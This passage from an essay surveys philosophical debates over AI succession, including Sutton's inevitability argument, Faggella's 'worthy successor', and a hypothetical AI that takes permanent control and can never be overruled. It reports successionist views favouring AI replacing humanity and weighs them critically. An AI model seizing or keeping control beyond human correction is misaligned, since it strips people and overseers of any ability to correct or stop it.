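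AI successors and human descendants also differ in how fast they change. Children start out helpless and depend on adults for nearly 20 years, so adults have time to teach them and can give up power gradually. People can debate a change in marriage law for decades before it happens. By contrast, AI companies replace their systems every few months, and a new system could be more capable than its makers from its first day. Hanson expects human culture to change much faster too, but human children would still need years to grow up.

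*Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* argues that even if Hanson is right and human descendants would come to value things we find worthless, earlier humans wouldn't endorse that drift either. The drift would be a second problem, and it wouldn't make an AI successor with other goals acceptable. Carlsmith similarly thinks that if we care about the future, the prospect of a worthless one is a reason to try to influence it.

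Hanson usually answers by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith points out that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values. Creatures that loved suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us if they understood us fully. If full understanding would have led Aristotle to see that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this test gives Hanson little support, because he thinks that reasoning had little to do with most changes in values.

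### Would the same fear condemn other people?

Carlsmith thinks Hanson is right that some arguments against trusting AI also apply to humans. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. For example, if an all-powerful AI had every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why small differences between people's values wouldn't be just as disastrous.

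Two sets of values can agree about ordinary life and disagree about extremes. Somebody who wants as much happiness as possible and somebody who wants as little suffering as possible will both support hospitals. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a route through the city and end in different towns. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would stop you from trusting anyone else with the future, or even yourself next year, since a book might have changed your values by then.

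Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and suggests questioning the assumptions behind it, including that some agent will gain complete control and pursue a single set of values to the extreme. Without that assumption, small differences in values matter much less. The fragility argument therefore supports keeping power divided at least as well as it supports distrusting machines in particular.

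*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* quotes a comment arguing that if it were bad for us whenever powerful beings with different values joined the world, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. Yet few people think they would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Newcomers reduce everyone else's share of influence, but they also grow food, invent things and trade. AIs might bring the same benefits, but they might also be able to overpower everyone else, which no ordinary newcomer can do.

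### The case for succession

Some people think it could be good for AI to take over from humans in deciding the future, or even to replace humans entirely. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism. Its supporters disagree about what would make a successor acceptable.

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to carry on human culture and saw them as humanity's offspring. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time and then fade away, as elderly parents do, although some might move their own minds into machines. In his view, the robots are our children only if they continue something we began.

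Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable, in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025). His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

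Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to technologically enhanced humans. He encourages people to be proud of this, as a step from a universe of self-replicating things to one of things designed by minds. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring. He also wants change to be voluntary, and *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) favours decentralised cooperation over centralised control.

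Even if all four steps are correct, they don't show that the result will be good. Patel accepts them but points out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what would come next. Sutton says it would be aggressive to insist that the whole future go our way, and asks whether any values are universal. Patel doubts that any are, but says parents can teach their children to be honest without planning their careers or settling what morality is.

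Sutton's technical forecast also weakens the case for seeing AIs as our children. In the 2026 talk, he predicts that future AI will learn from its own experience instead of from human data. If he is right, it may inherit much less human culture than Hanson and Moravec expect.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so valuable that we would prefer it to run the future instead of us. He doesn't think inheritance alone would make a successor worthy. It would have to be conscious and keep expanding what he calls potentia, roughly the range of abilities with which living things persist and act. He doesn't expect an AI race to produce such a successor by default, so he supports international coordination to avoid building an unworthy one.

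Matthew Barnett, the critic of Yudkowsky discussed earlier, takes a milder position in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts. He would bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with their children.

### What the critics say

Critics of successionism object that its supporters reduce what people love to an abstract quantity and then look for something that has more of it. They compare this to replacing a forest with plastic trees because the plastic ones would be greener. A defender can answer that plastic trees are a bad replacement, but that a forest with taller trees, more animals and no ticks might be better. But people who love a particular forest may want that forest to continue even if a better one could grow in its place, and people can feel the same way about humanity.

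Abstract measures can also give absurd results when something maximises them. Under one standard mathematical definition, random strings of symbols are the most complex, so an AI told to maximise complexity might fill the universe with static. Faggella's potentia is less precise, which makes it harder to refute but also harder to use as a test. Consciousness is hard to test for too. Hanson says we have "almost no data" about which physical systems are conscious.

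Even by their own standards, successionists should worry that an AI might be able to destroy humanity but lack some trait it needs to flourish for millions of years. If every ant were replaced with a version as clever as a pigeon but without the instinct to build nests or care for its young, ants would soon die out. Such a failure isn't necessarily likely for an AI, since a superintelligence could probably notice many of its own defects, but if it happened, nobody would be left to try again. Anyone who hopes for a worthy successor therefore has a strong reason to keep humans alive and able to correct mistakes.

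Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the view spreads because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and it hurts less if you can regard humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable. Hanson similarly traces his opponents' fear to an old instinct against powerful strangers, but neither explanation shows who is right.

### A successor that treats everyone well

Suppose an AI takes control without killing anyone. Every living person becomes and stays rich, healthy and safe. People choose their own friends and hobbies, but the AI decides everything that affects the wider world, and nobody can ever overrule it. Its decisions include what the laws are, who settles other planets and what kinds of mind come next.

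Existing people keep their lives in this case and lose all their control. Whether the things they value survive depends on what the AI does with the rest of the universe. The main positions disagree about which of these would be a loss:

| Position | Deaths of existing people | Loss of human control | Loss of what humans value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Yes, but human descendants pose the risk too | No, ancestors always lose it | Partly, but much would change anyway |
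| Moravec | Fading away is acceptable | No | Yes, if human culture ends |
| Sutton | Yes, if others impose it | Only if it is involuntary | Doubts that any values are universal |
| Faggella | Yes, but a worthy successor could outweigh it | No, if the successor is worthy | Mainly consciousness and potentia |
| Carlsmith | Yes, and it justifies self-defence | Depends on how the AI gained it | Yes, and it could be catastrophic |
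| Critics of successionism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson would probably prefer this outcome to much of what he expects from the future, since the old keep their comforts. He might object if the AI prevented any further change, because he wants descendants to be free to choose what they become. Sutton has more reason to object, because nobody agreed to the change and it puts all power in one place. Faggella would judge the outcome by the nature of the AI, so he would consider a caretaker without consciousness unworthy however kindly it treated people.

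In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which a group of humans love making paperclips. They obey the law, treat others well and make everybody richer, but they are so productive that they gradually gain most of the world's power. Everyone else keeps a large, secure share of property, and the rest of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith calls this a catastrophic waste of potential, but thinks it is very different from murder or theft. People may use force to defend themselves against an attacker, but not against neighbours just because those neighbours have an odd hobby and are getting richer.

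The AI in the test case is worse than the paperclip makers in one respect, because people's comforts depend entirely on its permission. To see whether this dependence matters in itself, suppose the AI always made the decisions that people would have made after careful thought. Whether someone still objects shows whether they value self-government for its own sake or mainly as protection.

Protection would matter a great deal in practice because nobody could guarantee that the AI would stay kind. If it had a 1% chance of changing its mind each year, it would have about a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years, and people would have no way to stop it.

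The promise to treat every living person well also leaves out people who don't exist yet. The AI could make life so pleasant that nobody had children, and humanity would end in about a century without the AI killing anyone. If only existing people can suffer a loss, nothing has gone wrong. Most people would probably think something had, although they might find it hard to say who was harmed.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

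Much of the dispute between Hanson and his critics is about factual questions: how closely trained AIs would resemble us, how fast human values would change without AI, and whether courts could still protect people from far more powerful machines. Experiments and history can help answer all three. Whether succession is inevitable is also partly a factual question, but the answer depends on what people decide to do. If governments agreed to limit AI and could enforce the agreement, the first step of Sutton's argument would fail.

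Whether an AI is conscious is a factual question too, although nobody knows how to settle it. Grace thinks it would be bad if the future contained only a process that made a number go up and experienced nothing. Hanson suggests that companies could cheaply give AIs experiences if customers wanted that, but neither the companies nor the customers could check whether it had worked.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. One person might regard AIs that love music and argue about Plato as humanity's children, while another might see them as strangers who had taken humanity's place. Evidence can't show whether it is a loss to live under a ruler who is always right, or how many happy machines would make up for human extinction. People who disagree on these questions could still agree that an AI shouldn't kill anyone, since almost every moral tradition condemns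 that.
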